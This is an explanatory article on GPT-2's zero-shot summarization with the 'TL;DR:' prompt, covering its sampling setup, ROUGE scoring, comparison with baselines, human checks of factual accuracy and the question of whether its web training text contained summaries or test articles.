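# GPT-2's zero-shot summarization with the prompt "TL;DR:"

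## The GPT-2 experiment and how summaries are scored

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text based on the text so far. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, having trained it only to predict the next word of web pages. OpenAI reported that when "TL;DR:" followed a news article, the model continued with something like a rough summary of the article. On the standard automatic metrics, these summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. The result still became an early example in arguments that models gain abilities nobody set out to build through pretraining, which is training on a large body of general text before any training for a particular task.

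### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. It handles a passage one token at a time, so the probability of a passage x made of tokens s₁ to sₙ is a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that comes next at each position in real text. To generate text, a program runs the model on some opening text, picks a token using the probabilities it gives, adds that token to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

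Summarization systems of the time learned from much more specific data. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, trained theirs on 287,226 news articles paired with human-written summaries. The network's encoder processes the article, and its decoder uses the encoder's results to produce the summary one word at a time. For each word w of the human summary, training lowers −log P(w), where P(w) is the probability that the decoder gave to that word. This is also next-word prediction, but the system predicts only the words of summaries, always with the matching article as input, and it needs several hundred thousand ready-made pairs to learn from. The simplest version of their system later served as one of the baselines for GPT-2.

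Their paper also distinguishes between extractive and abstractive summaries, which matters for judging GPT-2. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summary may use words and phrases not found in the source, as a person's summary normally does. Extraction is easier because copied sentences are already grammatical and mostly accurate.

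### GPT-2 and WebText

For the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. They call only the largest GPT-2, and its size is usually rounded to 1.5 billion. All four are transformers, neural networks that make each prediction by weighing information from all the earlier tokens in their context. The context holds at most 1,024 tokens, twice as many as in OpenAI's previous model, and anything beyond that limit doesn't affect the prediction.

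The training text, WebText, came from the open web. Existing web scrapes were large enough, but Radford and colleagues found that much of the content was unintelligible, and filtering a full scrape by hand would have been too expensive. Instead, they collected every outbound link on Reddit, a link-sharing and discussion site, that had received at least 3 karma, the site's measure of other users' approval. They took this as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. The team extracted the text from these 45 million links, removed duplicates and did some cleaning, which left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, with no links from after December 2017.

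They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. They did not select pages for any particular task. According to the paper, they wanted a collection as large and varied as possible, so that it would contain "natural language demonstrations of tasks" in many settings.

### Putting the task into the text

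To explain why a next-word predictor might be able to summarize, Radford and colleagues start with how statisticians describe a system that does one task. A summarizer models p(output | input), the probability of each possible summary given the article. A general system has to do different things with the same article, such as translate it or answer a question about it, so the input alone does not determine the output. It must therefore model p(output | input, task).

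Engineers had often built the task into the system's design, for instance by giving each task its own encoder and decoder. The GPT-2 paper instead describes the task in ordinary language, in the same sequence as the input and output. A translation example is then an instruction to translate to French, followed by the English text and the French text. In 2018, a model called MQAN had already learned many tasks from examples in this format, though its developers had prepared the examples for it.

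Because this layout puts the task, input and output in one stretch of text, p(output | input, task) is the probability of the last part given the earlier parts, which a language model already computes. Radford and colleagues also argue that a language model is trained to minimize the same prediction error as a supervised system, but on all the tokens instead of only the output tokens. If it reached the best possible result on all of them, it would therefore also have reached it on the outputs. They call this setting slightly toy-like, and the argument guarantees nothing about a real model, which stops well short of the best possible result. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

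In the summarization test, the input is the article, "TL;DR:" specifies the task, and the output is whatever the model writes next. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read" and dates back to at least 2002. Internet users write it to dismiss a text they didn't finish, and also to introduce a short summary of a long post, so a summary is a plausible continuation. The paper calls such text a task hint. This hint contains neither an explicit instruction nor the word "summary".

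### The test, step by step

The researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news stories with reference summaries. They did not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) or put worked examples in the prompt, so the summarization test was zero-shot in the strict sense. For translation, they first showed the model several pairs of English and French sentences. Articles in the collection average 781 tokens by See and colleagues' count, so a typical one fits into GPT-2's context with room for a summary, although the longest cannot have fitted whole.

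GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens by top-k random sampling with k = 2. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add to 1, and draws one token at random according to them. Suppose that after "The crash involved" the model gives "two" a probability of 0.30 and "three" a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.50 spread over thousands of alternatives. With k = 2, sampling keeps only "two" and "three". Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.60 and 0.40, so GPT-2 would pick "three" 40% of the time.

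The GPT-2 researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, for translation and reading comprehension. For summaries, they sampled from the two likeliest tokens (k = 2) and reported that this reduced repetition and gave more abstractive results. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows where the repetition comes from. In the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase is repeated. Greedy decoding can therefore get stuck in a loop, which an occasional second choice can break. Sampling probably makes summaries more abstractive for a similar reason. Once the model starts copying a sentence from the article, the next word of that sentence is often the likeliest token, and a random draw can interrupt the copying.

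Holtzman and colleagues studied free continuation of a text, and they expect less repetition in summarization, where the article limits what can sensibly come next. But Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, still found that summarizers they had trained on the same news stories repeated whole sentences.

The sampling method came from a paper on generating fiction, *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018), which drew each word from the 10 likeliest. Searching for the most probable story had produced stock phrases, while sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes produced very unlikely words, and a model continues badly from such mistakes if they were absent from its training data. The summaries' k of 2 is low even compared with that paper's 10, and Radford and colleagues set k to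 40 for the free-form samples in the GPT-2 paper. The summaries therefore stay close to the model's likeliest word at each step, but the words are still drawn at random, so a second run on the same article would usually give a different text.

Finally, the researchers kept the first three sentences of the 100 generated tokens as the summary. They had to set a length because "TL;DR:" doesn't specify one. As a control, they also ran the test without "TL;DR:", and the scores fell.

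### The reference summaries

The CNN/Daily Mail collection began as a reading test for machines. Both news sites published each story with a few bullet points summarizing parts of it. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) gathered about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, and turned the bullets into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding one name at a time. The bullets were useful because they reworded the story rather than simply copying sentences from it.

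Nallapati and colleagues made each reference summary by putting the hidden names back and joining the story's bullets in their original order, treating every bullet as a sentence. In the version that See and colleagues used, the reference summaries average 3.75 sentences and 56 tokens, and there are 11,490 articles for testing. Each article has only one reference summary. For a story about a director leaving a superhero film, the three bullets give the departure, the "creative differences" behind it and the planned release year. They omit the studio's statement and the lead actor's other film, either of which another competent editor might have kept.

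### ROUGE

Researchers compare a machine's summary with the reference using ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and phrases. Lin introduced it in the 2004 paper *ROUGE* to reduce the human work of evaluating summaries. Lin writes that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the main summarization contest of the day would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Each can be expressed in two ways. Recall, R, is the number of shared items divided by the number in the reference. Precision, P, is the number of shared items divided by the number in the machine's summary. Lin first defined these scores as recall alone, which has an obvious weakness, since a longer summary catches more of the reference's words. Evaluators used to deal with this by cutting all summaries to a fixed length, but the limit differed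 from one collection to the next and made results hard to compare. Nallapati and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The GPT-2 paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall. If a ten-word summary contains all six words of a six-word reference, its recall is 1, its precision is 6/10, and its F1 is 0.75.

ROUGE-L measures word order over longer stretches by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that series replaces the number of shared items in the formulas for recall and precision. Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, "the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. Their ROUGE-L scores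 are 3/4 and 2/4, because the first keeps three of the reference's words in order and the second keeps only two.

For example, the reference "two cars crashed on the bridge" and the machine summary "three cars crashed on the bridge" each have six words and share five of them, so recall, precision and F1 for ROUGE-1 are all 5/6. Each also has five pairs of neighbouring words, and they share all but the first, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 4/5. The longest common subsequence is "cars crashed on the bridge", five words out of six, so ROUGE-L is 5/6. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100. Radford and colleagues also report the mean of the three as R-AVG, which is 82.2 here. That is a very high score for a summary that gets the number of cars wrong, a mistake they report in GPT-2's own summaries.

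A true summary can score far lower. "Two vehicles collided on a bridge" shares only the words "two", "on" and "bridge" with the reference, and no pairs of neighbouring words. It therefore scores 1/2 on ROUGE-1, 0 on ROUGE-2 and 1/2 on ROUGE-L, for an R-AVG of 33.3.

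## Whether GPT-2 was really summarizing

A summary has to pick out what matters in a text, be shorter than the text, and state nothing that the text doesn't support. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026), a paper on improving automatic summaries, sets nearly the same conditions and adds that a summary should be readable. GPT-2's output was mostly readable. Its brevity is little evidence of summarizing, because the researchers stopped the model after 100 tokens and kept three sentences. GPT-2 was weak at picking out what mattered and at stating only what the text supported, although some of its output would count as a summary by any ordinary standard.

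### The scores

Radford and colleagues compared GPT-2 with four other methods on the CNN/Daily Mail test articles. Bottom-Up was the best of the trained systems at the time. Lead-3 uses an article's first three sentences as the summary, and Random-3 uses three random sentences. Seq2Seq with attention is the simplest version of See and colleagues' system. R-AVG, the first column of scores, is the average of the other three columns.

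| Method | R-AVG | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 32.75 | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |
| Lead-3 | 31.55 | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 |
| Seq2Seq with attention | 23.99 | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 |
| Random-3 | 20.98 | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 |
| GPT-2 without the hint | 15.03 | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 |

Reporters put the main facts at the top of a story, so copying the opening is hard to beat. Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, has an average ROUGE score within 1.2 points of the best trained system and 10 points above GPT-2. GPT-2 beats Random-3, which copies three random sentences, by only 0.42 points, and it scores lower than Random-3 on ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap (8.27 against 8.63).

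Copying probably explains that loss. Random-3 copies whole sentences, so every word pair in them comes from the article, as do many of the word pairs in the reference summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports that about 46% of the word pairs in CNN's reference summaries also occur in the article. A system that rewords the article loses some of these matches. Still, Random-3 selects sentences without regard to importance, and a summarizer that found the important ones should beat it by more than 0.42 points.

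### With and without the hint

When the researchers left out "TL;DR:", GPT-2's R-AVG fell from 21.40 to 15.03. The model and the articles were the same, so the prompt must have changed what the model wrote. Radford and colleagues conclude that ordinary language can trigger task-specific behaviour in a language model.

The drop in score without the hint doesn't show whether GPT-2 was condensing the article or merely restating parts of it. Without the hint, a next-word predictor would naturally continue the news story or write whatever might follow it on a web page. Such text brings in new material, which rarely matches a summary of the article. After "TL;DR:", the model goes back over what the article has already covered, which would raise its score whether it was condensing or restating.

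Random-3, which picks three sentences from the article at random, scores 5.95 points higher than GPT-2 without the hint. This is 93% of the gain that "TL;DR:" produced. A model that had learned only to repeat parts of the article could therefore have scored nearly the same as GPT-2 did, both with and without the hint.

Radford and colleagues report results only with and without "TL;DR:". A control with a different string would have been more informative. For example, "In other words:" invites a restatement but not necessarily a short account of the main points.

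Later researchers kept using "TL;DR:", and some tried alternatives, but on other models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used it to test summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) lists it alongside plain requests for a summary and a prompt in which a college roommate asks what the article means. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025), three chat models each got their best ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail with a different prompt. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so this result may not apply to GPT-2. But it suggests that a single wording is a poor measure of what a model can do, and "TL;DR:" may not have been the best choice for GPT-2.

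### The summaries themselves

Radford and colleagues looked at the summaries as well as the scores and noticed two problems. GPT-2 often focused on "recent content", meaning the part of the article closest to the end. This is especially a problem with news, where the end of a story usually matters least. GPT-2 also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

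One of the paper's three samples comes from an article about the war in Yemen. The article opens with Amina Ali Qassim, a grandmother who sheltered in a village mosque and whose family ran from their house just before missiles hit it. The reference summary reports that the family hid in the mosque and then fled the country, that thousands of others are sailing to Djibouti, and that Saudi Arabia is bombing Yemen to defeat the Houthi rebels.

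GPT-2's version begins "Yemen is in the middle of a civil war", then says that Saudi Arabia leads the bombing coalition and that the bombing has lasted for more than two months. It is short, fluent and clearly about the right subject, but it gives only the background to the story and doesn't mention Qassim, a mosque or anyone fleeing. GPT-2's 27 words and the reference's 35 have seven in common ("Yemen" twice, "Saudi", "Arabia", "been", "in" and "a"), which gives a ROUGE-1 of 22.6. The only word pair they share is "Saudi Arabia".

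The sample about private submarines is worse. The article is about billionaires buying submarines for underwater exploration, but GPT-2 describes a single model. It gives the vessel a maximum depth of 300 metres and then says it can reach the bottom of the ocean. It also recommends the submarine for "diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving".

GPT-2 did better on an article about a replica of a prehistoric cave in France. Its summary mentions the replica and its location, but only after a sentence about the original cave. The reference summary mistakenly gives the original cave the name that the article gives to the replica, so a system that got the name right would not get a higher ROUGE score for it.

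Three samples can't establish how often GPT-2 did well or badly, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen. It describes GPT-2 as "qualitatively performing the task", but calls the model's measured performance "rudimentary" and its zero-shot abilities in general "far from use-able" in practice.

### A follow-up with human judges

Later in 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues), by another OpenAI team, provided better evidence on whether the summaries were true. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model. They cut each article to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" and let the model write up to 75 tokens. Before any further training, the model scored an R-AVG of 20.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, close to the 21.4 in the original test despite the smaller model and different settings.

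The researchers then read 30 of these summaries and found only 6 in which the article supported every statement. They judged the summaries themselves, and the sample was small enough that a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 37% would fit the result. Even at 37%, most summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement. After training on the collection's article-summary pairs, the same model produced 19 accurate summaries out of 30.

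The main purpose of the work was to train the model on people's preferences. Labelers from the company Scale AI saw four summaries of an article and picked the best. The researchers used 60,000 of these judgements to train a second model to predict which summaries people would choose, then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write summaries that the second model rated highly. The fine-tuned version beat the original by 91% to 9% in a comparison on 1,024 articles, with three labelers voting on each.

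That 91% shows that the labelers preferred copied sentences to GPT-2's own wording, and it is a poor estimate of how much the summaries had improved. The fine-tuned model copied whole sentences from CNN/Daily Mail articles 98% of the time, and 29 of its 30 summaries were accurate as a result. The labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary, by 89% to 11%. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements and repetition, but not copying.

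The same paper has evidence that the original model sometimes did summarize. One article was about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental solar plane stuck in China on its way around the world. GPT-2 wrote that the plane "has been grounded in China for two weeks because of bad weather". The stop had actually lasted two and a half weeks, and the sentence doesn't identify the plane. But it gives the main news in fewer words than the article, so it does more than restate a passage.

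GPT-2 also showed a small sign of selection across many articles. Some stories in the collection open with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". GPT-2 began its summary with the article's first three words in 10.4% of all cases, but in only 1.0% of cases where the article had such a label. It apparently skipped openings that didn't belong in a summary. A less generous explanation is that these labels are unlikely to begin almost any new passage, summary or not.

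### Getting more from the same model

Some of GPT-2's weakness came from how the researchers generated text with it. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, repeated the test with the full-sized model and "TL;DR:", but always took the most likely token. The three ROUGE scores were 26.67, 7.79 and 23.93, for a mean of about 19.5. They had also prepared the articles differently, so the choice of tokens may not be the only reason for the small difference from the original 21.40.

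They then tried to make the model pay more attention to the article. At each step they calculated the probability of every possible next word w twice, once with the article in view and once with only the summary written so far. They combined the two in this way:

score(w) = p(w | article, summary so far) × p(w | summary so far)^α

With α at 0, this is the ordinary model. A negative α lowers the score of words that would have been likely even without the article. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.20 with the article and 0.16 without it, while another has 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. The ordinary model scores the first word higher. Setting α to −0.5 divides each word's probability with the article by the square root of its probability without it, so the first word scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.0.

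At that setting, the ROUGE scores rose to 29.87, 9.63 and 26.66, a mean of about 22.1. The model had not changed, so GPT-2's predictions contained more information about the article than the usual method extracted. The improvement fits with the bias toward recent text that Radford and colleagues had noticed, but much of it may come from the layout of news stories. Whitammer and colleagues attribute it to how useful the first few sentences are in CNN/Daily Mail articles, and the method hardly helped on a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

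Training on actual summaries made a much larger difference. *Think Big, Generate Quick* (2024) reports that the full-sized GPT-2 reached 40.47 on ROUGE-1 and 19.09 on ROUGE-2 after fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail, about level with Bottom-Up. The zero-shot scores were 29.34 and 8.27. The network was thus large enough to produce competitive summaries, but the "TL;DR:" prompt alone wasn't enough to elicit them.

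### Whether ROUGE was unfair to GPT-2

One could object that ROUGE gives lower scores to summaries that use different words from the references. Random-3 copies sentences from the article, and the references also copy from it in part, while GPT-2 often paraphrases. If so, the near tie between GPT-2 and Random-3 reflects the metric more than GPT-2's ability to summarize.

Research on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, supports the objection. Goyal and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that had been further trained to follow instructions. For each of 100 recent CNN articles, three people chose the best and worst of three summaries. GPT-3's summary came out best for 58% of the articles, compared with 36% for BRIO, a leading system fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, and 8% for a third model.

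ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. On 500 older CNN articles with reference summaries, GPT-3 scored 31.86 on ROUGE-1 and BRIO scored 38.49. GPT-3's scores were even lower than those earlier work had reported for Lead-3. BRIO had learned to imitate the style of the references, while GPT-3 wrote more general summaries that covered more of the article. A system can therefore score several ROUGE points lower than another even when people clearly prefer its summaries.

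This weakens any argument that GPT-2 wasn't summarizing because it scored like Random-3. It doesn't show that GPT-2's summaries were good, since people found false statements when they read them. Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries, whereas the smaller GPT-2 made at least one unsupported statement in 24 of 30 summaries. Sentences copied at random from an article report what it said, though they may miss its point.

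"TL;DR:" seems to have moved GPT-2 toward summarizing without making it reliable. GPT-2 often wrote briefly about the article's subject and occasionally found the main point. It was poor at separating the news from the background, and worse at keeping the details straight.

### Summaries by current models

Current models are far better, and the remaining errors are subtler. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material was harder than single news stories and included very long documents, groups of documents on one topic, scientific work rewritten for the public, and legal texts in 24 languages.

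Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for how much they conveyed and how faithful they were to the source. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that this fluency helps to explain why earlier studies found people preferring machine summaries, because people making a single overall judgement can favour smooth writing even when information is missing. Goyal and colleagues had asked for a single overall judgement, though on simpler material.

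The models made more factual errors than the human writers, especially when a claim required reasoning or combining several parts of a source. They also followed the order of the source more closely and condensed it less. Smaller models make more basic mistakes. Iyer and Caragea report that open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters often omit key details and add irrelevant material. They reduced the problem by raising the probability of word pairs that occur in the article, and human judges found the resulting summaries more faithful.

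Unsupported statements also appear in everyday products. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. Unlike GPT-2, Google's summaries draw on several web pages at once, and the analysis counted claims instead of whole summaries. As a rough comparison, a summary with three independent claims would have about a 70% chance of containing no unsupported claim at that error rate. The comparable figure in the 2019 follow-up was 20%.

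## Whether GPT-2 had been trained to summarize after all

OpenAI called the summarization test zero-shot, which can mean that the model was not fine-tuned for the task, that the prompt contained no worked examples, or that the pretraining text contained no demonstrations of the task. The "TL;DR:" test was zero-shot in the first two senses. The third is much more doubtful, because GPT-2 was trained on web text, and people on the web write "TL;DR" before summaries.

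### What OpenAI meant by zero-shot

Radford and colleagues used the term "zero-shot" for any test that left the model's parameters and design unchanged. They applied it to the translation test even though its prompt contained example sentence pairs. Their question-answering prompt also began with examples, which helped the model give answers of the right length.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used "zero-shot" more strictly. They pointed out that such pairs are effectively training examples, and recommended calling these tests "one-shot" or "few-shot", depending on the number of examples. Examples improved GPT-3's translations from French to English considerably. Its score on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100, was 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one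 and 39.2 with 64. GPT-2's summarization test is still zero-shot under the stricter usage.

Neither paper claims that the pretraining text was free of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues say that their terms leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. Radford and colleagues' hypothesis relied on such demonstrations. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because this would help it predict that text. They printed several passages from WebText in which a writer quotes some French and then translates it. In one, a man says in French that he is no fool and adds the English in brackets. Anyone who says GPT-2 learned to summarize without ever seeing a summary is therefore claiming more than its developers did.

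### Summaries that people write of their own posts

Before GPT-2, researchers had noticed that "TL;DR" marks ready-made training data for summarization. In *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) searched a large crawl of Reddit for the abbreviation and extracted nearly 4 million pairs of a text and its author's summary. See and colleagues had trained their news summarizer on fewer than a tenth as many pairs.

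Some forums required a "TL;DR". On TIFU, a section of Reddit where people confess their blunders, every post had to end with one describing the blunder and its consequences. Kim, Kim and Kim (2018), in *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks*, collected 42,984 of these posts with their summaries, and another 79,949 in which the title served as the summary. The posts with a "TL;DR" average 433 words, and their summaries average 23. In one post, a student describes going to a sporting event and finding, back home, that some schoolwork is missing. In the "TL;DR", the student writes that the textbook and notes are in Windsor, a five-hour drive away, and that the rest of the semester is ruined.

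A language model that trains on such a post is trained in nearly the same way as a supervised summarizer. No annotator has marked which part is the summary, but on the words after "TL;DR" the model has the same training objective as See and colleagues' summarizer had on news articles.

### How many of these summaries were in WebText

WebText probably contained few of the Reddit posts that Völske and colleagues had mined, because OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users linked to on other sites and mostly left out Reddit's own discussions. But "TL;DR" is also common elsewhere. OpenAI's model card for GPT-2 (2019), a short description of the model and its data, lists the 15 domains that supplied the most text. They include Blogspot, WordPress and GitHub, where bloggers and programmers often put a "TL;DR" on a long explanation.

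The GPT-2 paper doesn't report how often the abbreviation occurred, but public data would allow a good estimate. OpenAI released 250,000 documents from WebText's test set, which it had kept out of training, though its description of them doesn't include a count of the abbreviation either. An open replication of WebText has 8,013,769 documents, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*. The replication follows OpenAI's method but doesn't contain exactly the same pages, so the official sample is the better guide.

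That sample is about 3% as large as the training set. If one document in 10,000 had a summary marked "TL;DR", the sample would contain about 25 of them and the training set about 800. At one in 1,000, they would contain about 250 and 8,000. Both rates are invented, but even the higher one would give GPT-2 far fewer examples than See and colleagues' summarizer had.

A cue may work even if a model saw few examples of it in training. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They searched its training text for short labels ending in a colon that came just before translations. In 780 billion tokens, they found only 981 cases in which the label was a language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". Yet when they used these labels instead of the English names in zero-shot prompts, the share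 of PaLM's output in the correct language rose from 69% to 97% for translations out of English. The translations also improved, from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a score based on matching strings of letters.

PaLM is about 350 times the size of GPT-2, and its training data must have contained the word "Français" in many other places. "TL;DR" has fewer other uses, so GPT-2 had less to learn from.

### How a short cue could call up a task

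One theory of prompting helps to explain how a rare string could have such a large effect. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document follows a hidden "concept", which determines what tends to come after what. Short biographies, for example, usually go from a person's name to their nationality and then to their occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, its prediction is

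p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral averages the predictions of the output under each concept, weighting each prediction by the probability of that concept given the prompt.

To apply this to GPT-2, suppose that there are only two concepts, a text that ends with a summary and a text that simply carries on. After a news article, the model might give the summary concept a probability of 0.001. Now "TL;DR:" appears. Suppose that the string has a probability of 0.5 at this point in a text that ends with a summary, and 0.00005 in one that carries on. Bayes' rule multiplies each concept's earlier probability by the probability of the string under that concept, then rescales the results to add to 1:

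p(summary | article, "TL;DR:") = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00005) ≈ 0.91

Adding "TL;DR:" raises the probability of the summary concept from 0.1% to about 91%, because the cue is thousands of times more common in documents with this kind of summary than in texts that simply carry on. Without the cue, the model would still favor the concept of a text that carries on, which fits the much lower score that Radford and colleagues measured when they left it out.

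The theory doesn't strictly cover the "TL;DR:" prompt, which contains no worked examples. Xie and colleagues' proof is about prompts with several, and shows that the model's predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training text perfectly, whereas GPT-2 was still improving on WebText when training stopped. Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial for this.

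Even after choosing the right concept, the model must predict what a summary of this particular article would contain, and its examples were a poor match for CNN and Daily Mail articles. People mostly write "TL;DR" about their own posts, in the first person and in casual language. Kim and colleagues also found that the word pairs in TIFU summaries came from all parts of the post, while those in CNN/Daily Mail summaries were concentrated near the top of the article. If GPT-2 learned from texts like the TIFU posts, those texts would have done little to teach it to favour an article's opening, which may partly explain why it so often missed the news.

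Even if GPT-2 had been trained on thousands of "TL;DR" summaries, it still had to generalize to a kind of text that rarely has them. This is a more modest generalization than learning to summarize without any examples.

### Training without the demonstrations

Removing demonstrations from the training text and training the model again directly tests whether it needs them. Briakou and colleagues did this for translation, training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on samples of PaLM's training text. Each time, they removed more of the foreign-language material and replaced it with other text. Passages containing translations made up 0.5% of the full sample. The table gives the average zero-shot BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

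| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translations cut the small model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. The larger model could even translate after training on supposedly English-only text. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the foreign text their filters had missed, and of similarities between languages that share the Latin alphabet. GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, is much closer in size to the small model, which depended heavily on example translations.

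A newer experiment with models of nearly GPT-2's size had a similar result. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish. Removing the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages cut the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. When they instead restored documents that switched between languages without translating, it reached only 12.4.

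The ability can also fade if the demonstrations stop. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), models given translated text only at the start of training could translate at first but later lost the ability completely.

Translation may depend on demonstrations more than summarization does. A model can't work out from English text alone that "chien" means "dog", but a summary can reuse words already in the article. Shao and colleagues also found that removing the mixed-language documents lowered scores by about 10% on questions in one language about a passage in another, but changed scores on tests of understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

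An equivalent experiment on summarization would have to separate learning what "TL;DR" means from learning to summarize. Deleting every "TL;DR" from WebText would probably stop the prompt from working, but the model could still learn to summarize from abstracts, the opening paragraphs of news stories, or sentences that begin "in short". If it then summarized well after a different cue, that would mean "TL;DR" only prompted a skill the model had learned from other text. Filtering out every kind of summary would be much harder.

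Researchers could test this with less compute by further training an existing model instead of training one from scratch. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) continues training existing models on text in which random tokens replace the ends of certain repeated patterns, so that the models unlearn those patterns. For GPT-2, the equivalent would be to replace the words that follow "TL;DR" with random tokens.

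### Test articles in the training text

GPT-2's training data might also have included the test articles and their reference summaries. This is a separate problem from learning the task, because a model could memorize a few reference summaries without being able to summarize anything else. CNN is on the model card's list of WebText's 15 largest domains, and the test articles were online well before OpenAI stopped collecting links in December 2017. Both news sites published their bullet points with the stories, so a page in WebText could have included the reference summary as well as the article.

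Radford and colleagues checked for overlap by measuring what percentage of the eight-token runs in a test set also occurred in WebText. The average was 3.2% for common language-modelling test sets. They give no figure for CNN/Daily Mail. The closest figure they give is for CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. About 15% of its news passages, which also come from CNN, were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those.

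Wholesale memorization can't explain the summarization result, because the scores are too low. If WebText contained 15% of the test articles and GPT-2 recited the reference summary perfectly for each, those articles alone would add 15 points to its average ROUGE score. To average 21.40 overall, it would have to score only about 7.5 on the others, half of what it scored without any hint. GPT-2 also predicted its training text about as well as WebText pages it had never seen, which suggests that it hadn't memorized much of either news site.

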